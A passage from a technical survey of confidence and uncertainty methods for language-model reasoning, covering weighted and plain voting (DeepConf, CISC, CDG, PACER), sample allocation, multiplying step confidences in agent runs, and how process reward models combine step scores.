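| TrAC combined with 8 samples | 2.41 | 0.916 |

Voting takes more compute than the response times suggest, because the samples run in parallel and eight traces require roughly eight times as much generation as one. TrAC also benefits from labelled training data, but a version of voting trained on the same labels reached only 0.871, so the labels alone don't explain the difference.

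TrAC is most useful when the vote is unanimous. The chosen answer was wrong in 243 of 7,485 such cases. The vote share can't rank these cases, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the score based on the second answer alone had an AUROC of 0.839. But errors are so rare in this group that most flagged answers could be correct. For example, a threshold that caught 60% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct answers would flag 146 wrong answers and 724 correct ones.

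The method tests only whether the reasoning supports the answer, so the reasoning itself can still be wrong. If the agent has opened the page on the wrong bridge, asking again will still produce 1964. Yu and colleagues also report mixed results when they transferred the scorer to subjects other than mathematics. To use the method, a developer needs token probabilities and a way to continue a finished trace, which generally means running an open model.

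### How many samples to draw

The number of samples needed depends on their purpose. Three or four may be enough to find the most common answer if the model gives it much more often than any other. Estimating how often the model gives that answer, to within a few percentage points, can take hundreds. When samples are used to rank answers by reliability, the gains from adding more shrink quickly. In the table above, going from two samples to four raised the AUROC by 0.09, and going from four to eight raised it by only 0.02.

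A system can save samples by stopping once the result can no longer change. With a limit of twenty, it can stop as soon as one answer has eleven votes. If the model gives that answer 90% of the time, this takes about twelve samples on average. Stopping earlier, for example after three matching answers, saves more but risks choosing an answer that would have lost. It also makes vote shares harder to compare, since three out of three is much weaker evidence of a stable answer than twenty out of twenty. A system with a stopping rule should therefore calibrate its scores on votes collected under the same rule.

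*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of samples among many questions. It targets the self-consistency rate, the probability that a small vote picks the answer that would win with unlimited samples. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers, and gives its preferred answer 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second.

| Samples | Rate, 90% preference | Rate, 60% preference |
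|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.683 |
| 11 | Above 0.999 | 0.753 |

If each question starts with one sample, the first two extra samples should go to the easier question, where they add 0.072, compared with 0.048 for the harder one. After that, the harder question gains more from each extra pair until it has eleven samples. The method is based on always giving the next samples to the question that would gain the most.

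These preferences aren't known in advance. If all the questions are available at the start, Liu and colleagues update an estimate for each question after every sample. If questions arrive one at a time, the system draws four samples and counts the votes for each answer. A 4–0 split suggests an easy question and 1–1–1–1 a hard one. The system then uses data from earlier questions to set the number of further samples.

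The PETS paper measured how many traces each method needed before its vote on every question matched the winning answer among 64 traces. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, giving every question the same number of traces took 11,013 in total, while PETS took 2,780 when all the questions were available from the start, a saving of 75%. When questions arrived one at a time, the largest saving on GPQA was 55%. Some other savings were much smaller, and on the 2024 AIME problems with one model, PETS needed 83 traces in the one-at-a-time setting while equal allocation needed 82.

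The effect on accuracy was also small. With 2,780 traces on GPQA, PETS got 69.7% of the questions right and equal allocation got 68.9%. The target rewards agreement with the model's own majority, so extra samples improve accuracy only when that majority is right. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote among five samples is right only 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it covers. For a Llama model, the winning answers with the highest agreement were correct only 28.6% of the time, less often than those with the lowest.

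## Confidence along a reasoning trace and weighted voting

A plain vote counts every reasoning trace equally, even if the model went wrong partway through. Weighted voting gives more influence to traces that look more reliable. It first combines the thousands of token scores in each trace into a single trace score, then uses the trace scores as weights in the vote. The two stages can fail separately. For example, even a score that ranks the traces perfectly may not change which answer wins.

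### From token scores to a trace score

Most of these methods build on self-certainty, a measure that Kang, Zhao and Song proposed in 2025. It measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a shortened version that needs only the k most likely tokens, usually 20:

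token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p_j

Although the value is calculated from negative logs, a higher value means more confidence. It is high when the runners-up have tiny probabilities, which happens when the model strongly favours one token. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The value doesn't depend on which token the model then writes.

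The simplest trace score is the mean confidence over all tokens, but a mean can hide a sharp local drop. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 16 except for 2,000 tokens in the middle, where it falls to 8. Its mean is 15.2, higher than that of a trace that stays at 15 from start to end.

| Trace score | Trace with a collapse | Steady trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 15.2 | 15.0 |
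| Lowest group | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Lowest tenth of groups | About 10 | 15.0 |
| Tail | 16.0 | 15.0 |

The mean ranks the collapsed trace higher. Fu and colleagues designed DeepConf to use more local scores. It averages token confidence over sliding groups of up to 2,048 consecutive tokens, which smooths out harmless dips at single tokens. The lowest-group score is the smallest of these averages, and a milder version takes the mean of the lowest tenth of the groups. They report that sharp drops in confidence often come with repeated phrases such as "wait" and "think again", and that errors tend to follow.

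The tail score averages confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens, because the final steps matter most for the answer. It misses the collapse in the example because confidence recovers before the end. Ignoring the collapse may be right if the model corrected its mistake, but not if it continued with high confidence from a wrong intermediate result.

### How weights change a vote

In a weighted vote, each answer receives the sum of the scores of the traces that end in it:

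total for an answer = number of traces × their average score

An answer with fewer traces can therefore win only if its average score is higher by a factor greater than the ratio of the larger count to the smaller. The table shows one vote where weighting changes a wrong result to the right one, and another where it does the reverse. The last column replaces each score with its rank among the traces. The lowest score has rank 1, and tied scores share the average of their ranks.

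| | Right answer, trace scores | Wrong answer, trace scores | Plain count | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting corrects the vote | 16, 17, 17 | 11, 12, 12, 13 | Wrong, 4–3 | Right, 50–48 | Right, 18–10 |
| Weighting spoils the vote | 12, 12, 13 | 15, 23 | Right, 3–2 | Wrong, 38–37 | Wrong, 9–6 |

In the corrected vote, the right answer's average score is 1.39 times the wrong answer's, just above the 4/3 needed to win. In the spoiled vote, a single wrong trace with a score of 23 decides the result. If that trace had scored 16, the right answer would have won by 37 to 31 on the sum of scores but still lost on ranks. Ranks exaggerate small differences between scores, so they change more results, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

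### DeepConf on finished traces

The offline version of DeepConf has the model write all the traces first, typically 512 per question. It then ranks them by trace score, keeps the top 10% (about 51 traces) or 90%, and adds up their scores for each answer. Fu and colleagues tested it with five open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, and with some of the models on GPQA Diamond. These are some of their results with the tail score (HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students).

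| Model and problems | Plain vote | Weighted, all traces | Weighted, top 90% | Weighted, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |

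Weighting without discarding any traces changed the average by at most 0.2 percentage points for every trace score Fu and colleagues used. Raw confidence scores probably differ too little between traces to change the result unless the vote is close. Nearly all the gains and losses come from discarding nine out of ten traces. When the most confident traces share a wrong answer, the filter removes the traces that would have outvoted them.

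Keeping the top 10% of traces by lowest-group score beat plain voting in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in the other 8, by up to 4.7 points. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but raised accuracy by only 0.17 points on average. Keeping the top 10% by scores from the first tenth of each trace lowered average accuracy to 81.9%, probably because a model spends its opening tokens restating the problem and planning.

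### Abandoning weak traces early

The offline version saves no computation because it needs every trace in full. The online version uses the lowest-group score, which can never rise as a trace gets longer, so the system can stop generating a trace once its score drops below the cut-off.

For each question, the model first writes 16 complete traces. DeepConf-low sets the cut-off at the 90th percentile of these traces' lowest-group scores, and DeepConf-high sets it at the 10th. The system then starts further traces and abandons any whose current group average falls below the cut-off. It ends the vote when one answer holds 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches the limit of 512 used here.

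Each question gets its own cut-off, so the system compares a trace on a hard problem only with other traces on that problem. But the cut-off is based on little data, since the 90th percentile of 16 scores depends on the two or three best traces. When Fu and colleagues varied the size of the first batch from 8 to 32, accuracy usually stayed within a point of the offline result.

| Model and problems | Plain vote, 512 traces | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved | DeepConf-high | Tokens saved |
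|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 32.0% |

BRUMO is another university mathematics contest. The paper's two headline figures, 99.9% accuracy and 84.7% fewer tokens, both come from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, but from different versions of the method. The offline version reached 99.9% accuracy after generating all 512 traces in full. The online version used 84.7% fewer tokens and reached 97.9% accuracy.

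Much of DeepConf's token savings comes from ending the vote early rather than from abandoning weak traces. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, plain voting used 200 million tokens. DeepConf-high used 194 million when it had to reach the limit of 512 traces and 88 million when it could stop at 95% agreement. DeepConf-low used 140 million and 66 million under the same two conditions. A plain vote can also stop once its result is clear, so comparing DeepConf with 512 full traces overstates how much the confidence scores save.

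### Weights have to compare traces on the same question

Confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC, can take its weights from the model's stated confidence instead of its token probabilities. Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced it in 2025. As Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, describe the procedure, a critic model reads each trace and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. The system converts the ratings c for one question into weights and adds them up for each answer:

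weight of trace i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ exp(c_j / T)

The developer chooses T using held-out questions. At T = 1, a trace rated 0.9 has 1.1 times the weight of one rated 0.8, while at T = 0.05 it has 7.4 times the weight. A very high T gives an unweighted vote, and at a very low T the highest-rated trace alone determines the answer.

Taubenfeld and colleagues pointed out that these weights must separate right from wrong traces for the same question, and that calibration across questions doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model rates every trace 0.9 on easy questions, where 90% of its traces are right, and 0.3 on hard questions, where 30% are right. The ratings are perfectly calibrated, but all traces for any one question have the same weight, so the weighted vote always picks the same answer as an unweighted one.

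CISC also needs an extra model call for every trace. VecCISC makes fewer calls. It uses text embeddings to group traces that share an answer into clusters of similar reasoning, and a critic model rates one typical trace from each cluster. Across five small or older models and five datasets, this cut critic calls by 30% to 35%, depending on the clustering method. Petullo and colleagues report that accuracy matched or exceeded CISC's. They also report a 47% reduction in total tokens, but their other figures imply a reduction of about 28%, because the critic used 77% of all tokens and the better clustering method cut the critic's tokens by 36.2%.

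### What token certainty predicts

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well token scores distinguish right from wrong traces for one question and, separately, easy from hard questions. They drew 512 traces per question from each of five open models, using 258 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. One of their measures, the logit gap, is the difference in log probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens. The table shows the results for scores averaged over the whole trace.

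| Measure | Right against wrong traces, same question | Easier against harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log of the highest probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The middle column is an AUROC. The right-hand column is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. In both columns, guessing would give 0.5. Every measure was better at identifying easy questions than correct traces, although part of the difference came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When Zhou and colleagues left those out, the logit gap's figure for questions fell to 0.666, no longer clearly different from its 0.615 for traces.

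As with claims from different responses, pooling traces from all questions hides the logit gap's weakness at ranking traces from the same question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.80, but about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong traces came from different questions. It ranked only 58% of the same-question pairs correctly.

The two kinds of information also appear in different parts of the trace. Confidence in the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions nearly as well as confidence in the whole trace (0.723), but its AUROC for traces on the same question was 0.500, which is chance. That AUROC rose to 0.626 for the last 1,000 tokens and 0.651 for the last 5% of the trace. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens made almost no difference, so the signal isn't just the model's confidence in the digits of its answer. These results favour DeepConf's tail score over a mean.

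Token scores also depend on the kind of text. Self-certainty averaged 19.5 on tokens with digits and 11.7 on ordinary words. At those averages, a trace with 40% digits and 60% words would score 14.8, and one with 20% digits and 80% words would score 13.3, even if the model was equally sure of its reasoning in both. This could give a wrong trace full of arithmetic too much weight. Leaving out the digits raised the AUROC for traces on the same question by less than 0.01 on average, so it doesn't solve the problem.

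### Scoring the change in confidence

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence tends to rise between the start and the end of a correct trace, while in wrong traces it rises less or falls. Their method, Confidence Dynamic Gain (CDG), adds this change to the mean:

trace score = mean confidence + β × (last tenth − first tenth)

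total for an answer = (number of traces)^α × average trace score

With α = 0.5, the method uses the square root of the count, so an answer with sixteen traces leads one with nine by 4 to 3 before it applies the scores. This makes it much easier for confidence to change the winner. Wang and colleagues tested CDG with four models on four sets of mathematics problems, using 512 traces per question.

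| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 69.2% |
| DeepConf, tail score, top 10% | 72.9% |
| CDG without the change in confidence (β = 0) | 70.0% |
| CDG with full counts (α = 1) | 72.9% |
| CDG with the end of the trace only, start not subtracted | 70.2% |
| CDG | 74.6% |

CDG gets about 8 more of the 480 combinations of model and question right than DeepConf does. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They argue that correct traces take different routes but end in the same answer, so training strengthens the endings most. They excluded Qwen3 because its training controls entropy in a way that disrupts the pattern. CDG needs some labelled questions to set β, which was 10 for two of the models and 3 for the other two.

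It isn't clear that the start of the trace carries useful information. Suppose two traces both start with a confidence of 14, and end at 16 and 15, with means of 15 and 14.5. With β = 10, their CDG scores are 35 and 24.5, a ratio of 1.43. Without subtracting the start, the scores are 175 and 164.5, a ratio of 1.06, so the answer with the most traces would nearly always win the vote. Subtraction may help mainly by making the weights less equal. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that opening tokens don't separate right from wrong traces on the same question, though they mostly used other models.

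### Learning from the whole confidence curve

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used a small convolutional network, NeuralConf, rather than a formula to predict whether a trace is correct. Its only input is the sequence of confidences for the trace's last 2,048 tokens. For each of three benchmarks, they trained it on 600 labelled questions and tested it on 300 others, with 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

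| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.33% | 94.67% | 81.67% |
| Tail score, top 90% | 93.67% | 94.67% | 82.00% |
| Tail score, top 10% | 92.33% | 93.67% | 74.67% |
| NeuralConf weights | 94.07% | 94.93% | 82.40% |

NeuralConf had a clearly higher AUROC than the tail score, but it answered only about two more questions correctly than plain voting on GSM8K and MMLU, and one more on MATH. If a network learns partly to recognise hard questions, that will raise its pooled AUROC but won't change any vote. Keeping only the top 10% of traces left about 13 of 128 to vote and did badly here, lowering accuracy on MMLU by seven points.

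### Counting divergent tokens

Some methods score a trace from selected tokens only. UQAC, for example, uses the model's attention weights to find the tokens that matter most for the answer and multiplies their probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept UQAC's selected tokens but replaced all their probabilities with one constant, which generally improved calibration. The score then depends only on how many tokens are selected. With a constant of 0.9, it is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty. The useful part of UQAC's score therefore seems to have been the number of selected tokens rather than their probabilities.

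Li and colleagues therefore count tokens directly, but choose them by comparing two models. A second model processes the finished trace, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures, in bits, how much the two models' next-token distributions differ at each position. The same calculation gives the epistemic part of the uncertainty in TokUR. A token counts as divergent if the result exceeds 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models or 0.85 for Gemma 3. The confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each divergent token, so three divergent tokens give 0.68. It reaches its minimum of 0.05 at ten divergent tokens.

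Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, this count had an average expected calibration error of 13.0%, compared with 30.8% for UQAC and 39.3% for the geometric mean of all token probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.753, only slightly better than the ordinary token averages, which scored about 0.73. These tests measured calibration and ranking, not voting, so they don't show that the count would make a good voting weight.

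The method also works for a model whose probabilities are hidden, as long as the developer has the full reasoning text, because two open models can do the comparison. On DeepSeek-V3.2 traces for AIME 2024, using the count of divergent tokens instead of stated confidence lowered the calibration error from 40.8% to 13.5%, but also lowered AUROC from 0.855 to 0.671. Li and colleagues got better results by combining the two. They raised the stated confidence to the power of the count plus four, so a stated 0.95 with three divergent tokens becomes 0.95⁷ = 0.70. This gave a calibration error of 6.3% and an AUROC of 0.858.

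### Voting methods on the same traces

Zhou and colleagues compared voting methods on identical sets of 256 traces per question, so any difference in results comes from how each method chooses the answer. Their own method ranks traces by the logit gap over the last 500 tokens and weights each trace's vote by its rank.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
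| Plain majority vote | 83.41% | 81.40% | 71.32% | 78.71% |
| Rank-weighted vote, last 500 tokens | 85.59% | 81.79% | 71.76% | 79.71% |
| Rank-weighted vote, self-certainty | 85.78% | 81.58% | 71.53% | 79.63% |
| DeepConf, tail score, top 10% | 86.60% | 79.58% | 71.68% | 79.29% |
| DeepConf, tail score, top 90% | 84.47% | 81.38% | 71.48% | 79.11% |
| DeepConf, lowest tenth of groups, top 10% | 83.77% | 78.10% | 70.66% | 77.51% |
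| Single trace with the highest self-certainty | 80.94% | 71.53% | 69.07% | 73.85% |

Weighting votes by self-certainty did almost a point better than plain voting, but using self-certainty to pick a single trace did almost five points worse. Within a question, the score is only weakly related to correctness, and the trace with the highest of 256 scores may be unusual rather than good. One such trace rarely changes the result of a weighted vote.

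The best method gained only one point over the plain vote. Most of that came from AIME 2024, where it gained 2.2 points, or about two-thirds of a question per model on a set of 30. For GPT-OSS-20B, whose token scores barely separated right from wrong traces on the same question, the best weighted vote and the plain vote both scored about 85%.

Weighting also adds little when one answer is far ahead. If 80% of traces give one answer and 20% give another, the smaller group needs an average weight more than four times as high to win. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four wrong traces each have a weight of 1 and one right trace has a weight of 2. The score ranks the right trace above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2.

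Drawing fewer traces can matter more than weighting them. A plain vote over 32 traces reached 78.27% with an eighth of the tokens needed for 256, so the other 224 traces added less than half a point. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw traces only until 32 have confident openings, up to a limit of 256, and then apply the rank-weighted vote. This method reached 79.54% with 17.6% of the tokens. DeepConf-low reached 76.89% with the same share of tokens, and DeepConf-high reached 79.00% with 55.5%.

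### Letting traces revise their answers

Weighting can't correct a vote in which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PACER, which adds one step after online DeepConf. PACER writes a short summary of the leading answers, giving the number of traces that reached each one and an excerpt from the most confident of them. The model then uses the summary to review each surviving trace once, and may change that trace's answer before the final weighted vote.

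On HMMT 2025, PACER with GPT-OSS-120B solved 28 of 30 problems, compared with 25 for online DeepConf, which is a promising but small difference. The PACER paper also labels DeepConf's confidence formula as uncertainty, so a developer who followed its equations literally would abandon the most confident traces.

Revision can turn right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. If 60% of traces are right, revision raises their average accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it turns right ones wrong. The revised answers are also no longer independent, because every review uses the same summary. Agreement among 90% of traces after revision is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among traces written separately.

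## Why confidence in steps does not multiply into confidence in a run

Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying an agent's confidences in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Calibrated confidences match how often each step succeeds, but they don't show whether the steps tend to succeed and fail together.

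### Two steps and one coin

Suppose an agent takes two steps, and the same fair coin flip decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

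For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact answer is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two success rates of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The simple product can't be far wrong here, because the true value must be between 0.80 and 0.90. Over many steps the possible range is much wider, as with the twenty claims discussed earlier.

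With three or more steps, even the correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to calculate the probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose the first two steps each succeed when their own fair coin lands heads, and the third succeeds when the two coins match. Each step succeeds half the time and every pair of steps is independent, so multiplying gives 1/8. But all three steps succeed whenever both coins land heads, which happens 1/4 of the time.

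### The exact product and the hazard

There is a product that is always right, however the steps depend on each other:

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

R is the chance that all T steps succeed, and q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the example with two rates of 0.9, q₂ is 0.855/0.9 = 0.95. The second step succeeds 95% of the time after a good first step and only 45% of the time after a bad one, or 90% of the time overall. The simple product uses the overall rate, so it includes the second step's performance in runs that had already failed.

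Lin and colleagues call q_t the survival factor. The hazard, a term from the statistics of lifetimes, is λ_t = 1 − q_t. It is the chance that a run fails at step t, given that it has gone well so far. If the hazard is the same at every step, R = (1 − λ)^T.

| Hazard at each step | Success after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
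| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that under a constant hazard, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At a hazard of 2% per step, the first error comes at step 50 on average, but more than half of runs have gone wrong by step 35.

Measuring the hazard late in a run takes a lot of data, because only runs that are still free of errors provide evidence. With 1,000 labelled runs and a hazard of 2% per step, about 370 reach step 50 without an error, and only about seven of those fail there. With a hazard of 10%, about six runs would reach step 50 without an error.

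An agent's confidences in its steps can be multiplied into a confidence in the run only if each one assumes that all earlier steps went well. The agent may not know whether they did, as in the bridge task. Methods such as SAUP and UProp are designed to carry uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones.

### When the simple product is too low

Let p_t be the accuracy of step t across all runs, including those that had already gone wrong. Lin and colleagues prove that the error of the simple product is no larger than the sum of the gaps between the survival factors and these accuracies:

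|R − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_T − p_T|

They also show what determines each gap:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

R_{k−1} is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding. In the two-step example, the bound is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, slightly above the actual error of 0.045.

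The bound becomes less useful as runs get longer. The last factor in the formula rises from 0.33 when a clean record has a probability of 0.9 to 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 3 at 0.1, so a weak correlation can produce a large gap late in a run. The bound also counts every gap at full size, whereas the exact error multiplies each gap by the success rates of the other steps. For twenty steps with success rates of 0.9, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

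The sign of the gap is often more useful than its size. If steps are more likely to succeed after a clean record, every q_k is at least as large as p_k, so the product of the average accuracies is too low. Positive dependence therefore can't explain a product of confidences that is far too high. The likely cause is that the individual confidences are too high, although confidences that rise and fall together when the outcomes don't could also contribute.

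Differences in difficulty are a common source of positive dependence, and good confidence scores can account for them. In the earlier example, claims were 99% accurate in most responses and 59% accurate in the rest, and multiplying the average accuracy gave about half the true chance of a perfect response. A scorer that gave claims 0.99 in the first group and 0.59 in the second could multiply its scores and be right on average.

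### Dependence in practice

Lin and colleagues tested the formulas on chains of four unrelated questions, which Qwen2.5-32B answered either in one shared context or in separate ones. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. For each of the four conditions, they ran 150 chains and compared the product of the stated confidences with a small logistic regression trained on summaries of those confidences, such as the mean and minimum.

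| Questions | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chains fully correct | Chain ECE, product | Chain ECE, trained | Correlation of step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 78% | 0.18 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K, separate | 79% | 0.18 | 38% | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 74% | 0.16 | 29% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73% | 0.20 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

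Multiplying made the calibration error two to three times as large. For GSM8K questions in a shared context, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.84, while the product of the actual step accuracies was 0.37 and the true success rate was 0.42. Inflated confidences raised the estimate by 0.47, and ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.05. The trained regression removed most of the error without any information about dependence, so the main problem was the step confidences rather than multiplying them.

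This experiment is weak evidence about how strongly steps depend on each other in real agents. No question needed the answer to an earlier one, so the shared context was the only possible link. Only one of the four correlations was clearly above zero, and even that one might not be after correcting for testing four conditions.

ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by text commands, is closer to real agent work. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on 512 episodes and kept 416 from Llama-3.1-8B, with each episode limited to 50 steps. ALFWorld's expert planner can calculate the shortest remaining plan from any position, so they could label every step exactly. They ran each game several times and measured the correlation within games, so that differences in difficulty would not inflate it.

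| A step counts as correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The environment accepts the action | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| It shortens the remaining plan | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The figures are correlations between success at a step and success at every earlier step. All are positive, though the 0.02 could be due to chance. The first label is so lenient that about 96% of Llama's steps count as correct, which leaves little variation to measure.

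Even under this lenient label, the simple product was clearly too low for Qwen. At step 20 it was 0.49, while the actual rate of clean records was 0.62, an error of 0.13 that was within the bound of 0.23. At step 50 the product was 0.14 and the actual rate was 0.27, but the bound had grown to 0.76. These results come from one simulated environment and two fairly small models, and the labels depend on the planner's definition of progress.

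### What counts as a successful step

The coin example relies on labels that judge each step by its own local goal. We could instead call a step successful if the task can still succeed after it. With that label, the run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. In the version of the coin example where the run always fails, the task can no longer succeed after the first step, so that step is always labeled "failed" and a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated.

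The two labels can place the failure at different steps. In the bridge task, opening the page on the road bridge is locally wrong, but writing a paragraph that matches the page and sending it to the right person could both count as locally correct. The agent could still have gone back and opened the right page at any point before it sent the email, so under the other label, the step that fails is sending the email.

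Multiplication is valid when each step's label records whether the task can still succeed, but that label is hard to obtain because a reviewer must know what could happen next. A reviewer can often judge whether a search or a calculation is correct just by looking at it. However, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that this local correctness is poorly defined in long tasks, because several actions may be reasonable at the same point. In the method it describes, the agent states with each action the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed. This forecast already covers the rest of the run, so the probabilities don't need to be multiplied.

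### Process reward models

The same choice of label affects process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, usually in mathematics. They are often used for best-of-N selection, where a system samples N solutions, combines each solution's step scores into one score, and returns the highest-scoring solution.

In an early version of this approach, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculated it by multiplying the step probabilities. The labels stopped at the first wrong step, so every labelled step followed only correct ones. Each step's score is therefore close to the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps were, and probabilities of that kind can properly be multiplied.

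Human labels are expensive, so many developers use the model's continuations instead. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and counted how many attempts reached the right answer. The share of successful attempts, called a soft label, estimates the chance of eventual success. A hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds, which roughly tests whether success is still possible.

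If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last score is already the answer. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 mean that the solution has had an 80% chance all along and that the later steps have added no new doubt. Multiplying them gives 0.51, because it counts the same doubt three times. The correct factors are the changes from one score to the next:

last score = first score × (second / first) × (third / second)

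Here that is 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. The minimum has a similar fault. If the scores rise from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.9 because the model found a good approach after a poor start, the minimum is still 0.4 and the product is about 0.25, even though the latest estimate is 0.9.

Scores trained on future success are also less suited to finding mistakes, because a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step or the wrong answer from a correct one. Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels for finding the first wrong step in a solution and for choosing the best of eight solutions.

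| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tasks. Best-of-eight selection counts any solution with the right answer as correct, even if its reasoning is faulty, so a scorer is not penalized for missing faulty steps. None of the three beat a plain majority vote, which got 66.2%.

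### Product, minimum and last score in tests

Published comparisons partly support choosing the rule for combining step scores to match the type of label used in training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports that, for a model trained on soft labels, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum. Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They also noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

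Zhang and colleagues expected the last score to suit models trained on continuations, and the product or minimum to suit those trained on human or judge labels. They report that this held in their comparison of labelling methods, but their larger set of results fits the pattern less consistently. These are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks when the scores are used to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

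| Process reward model | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Continuations | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
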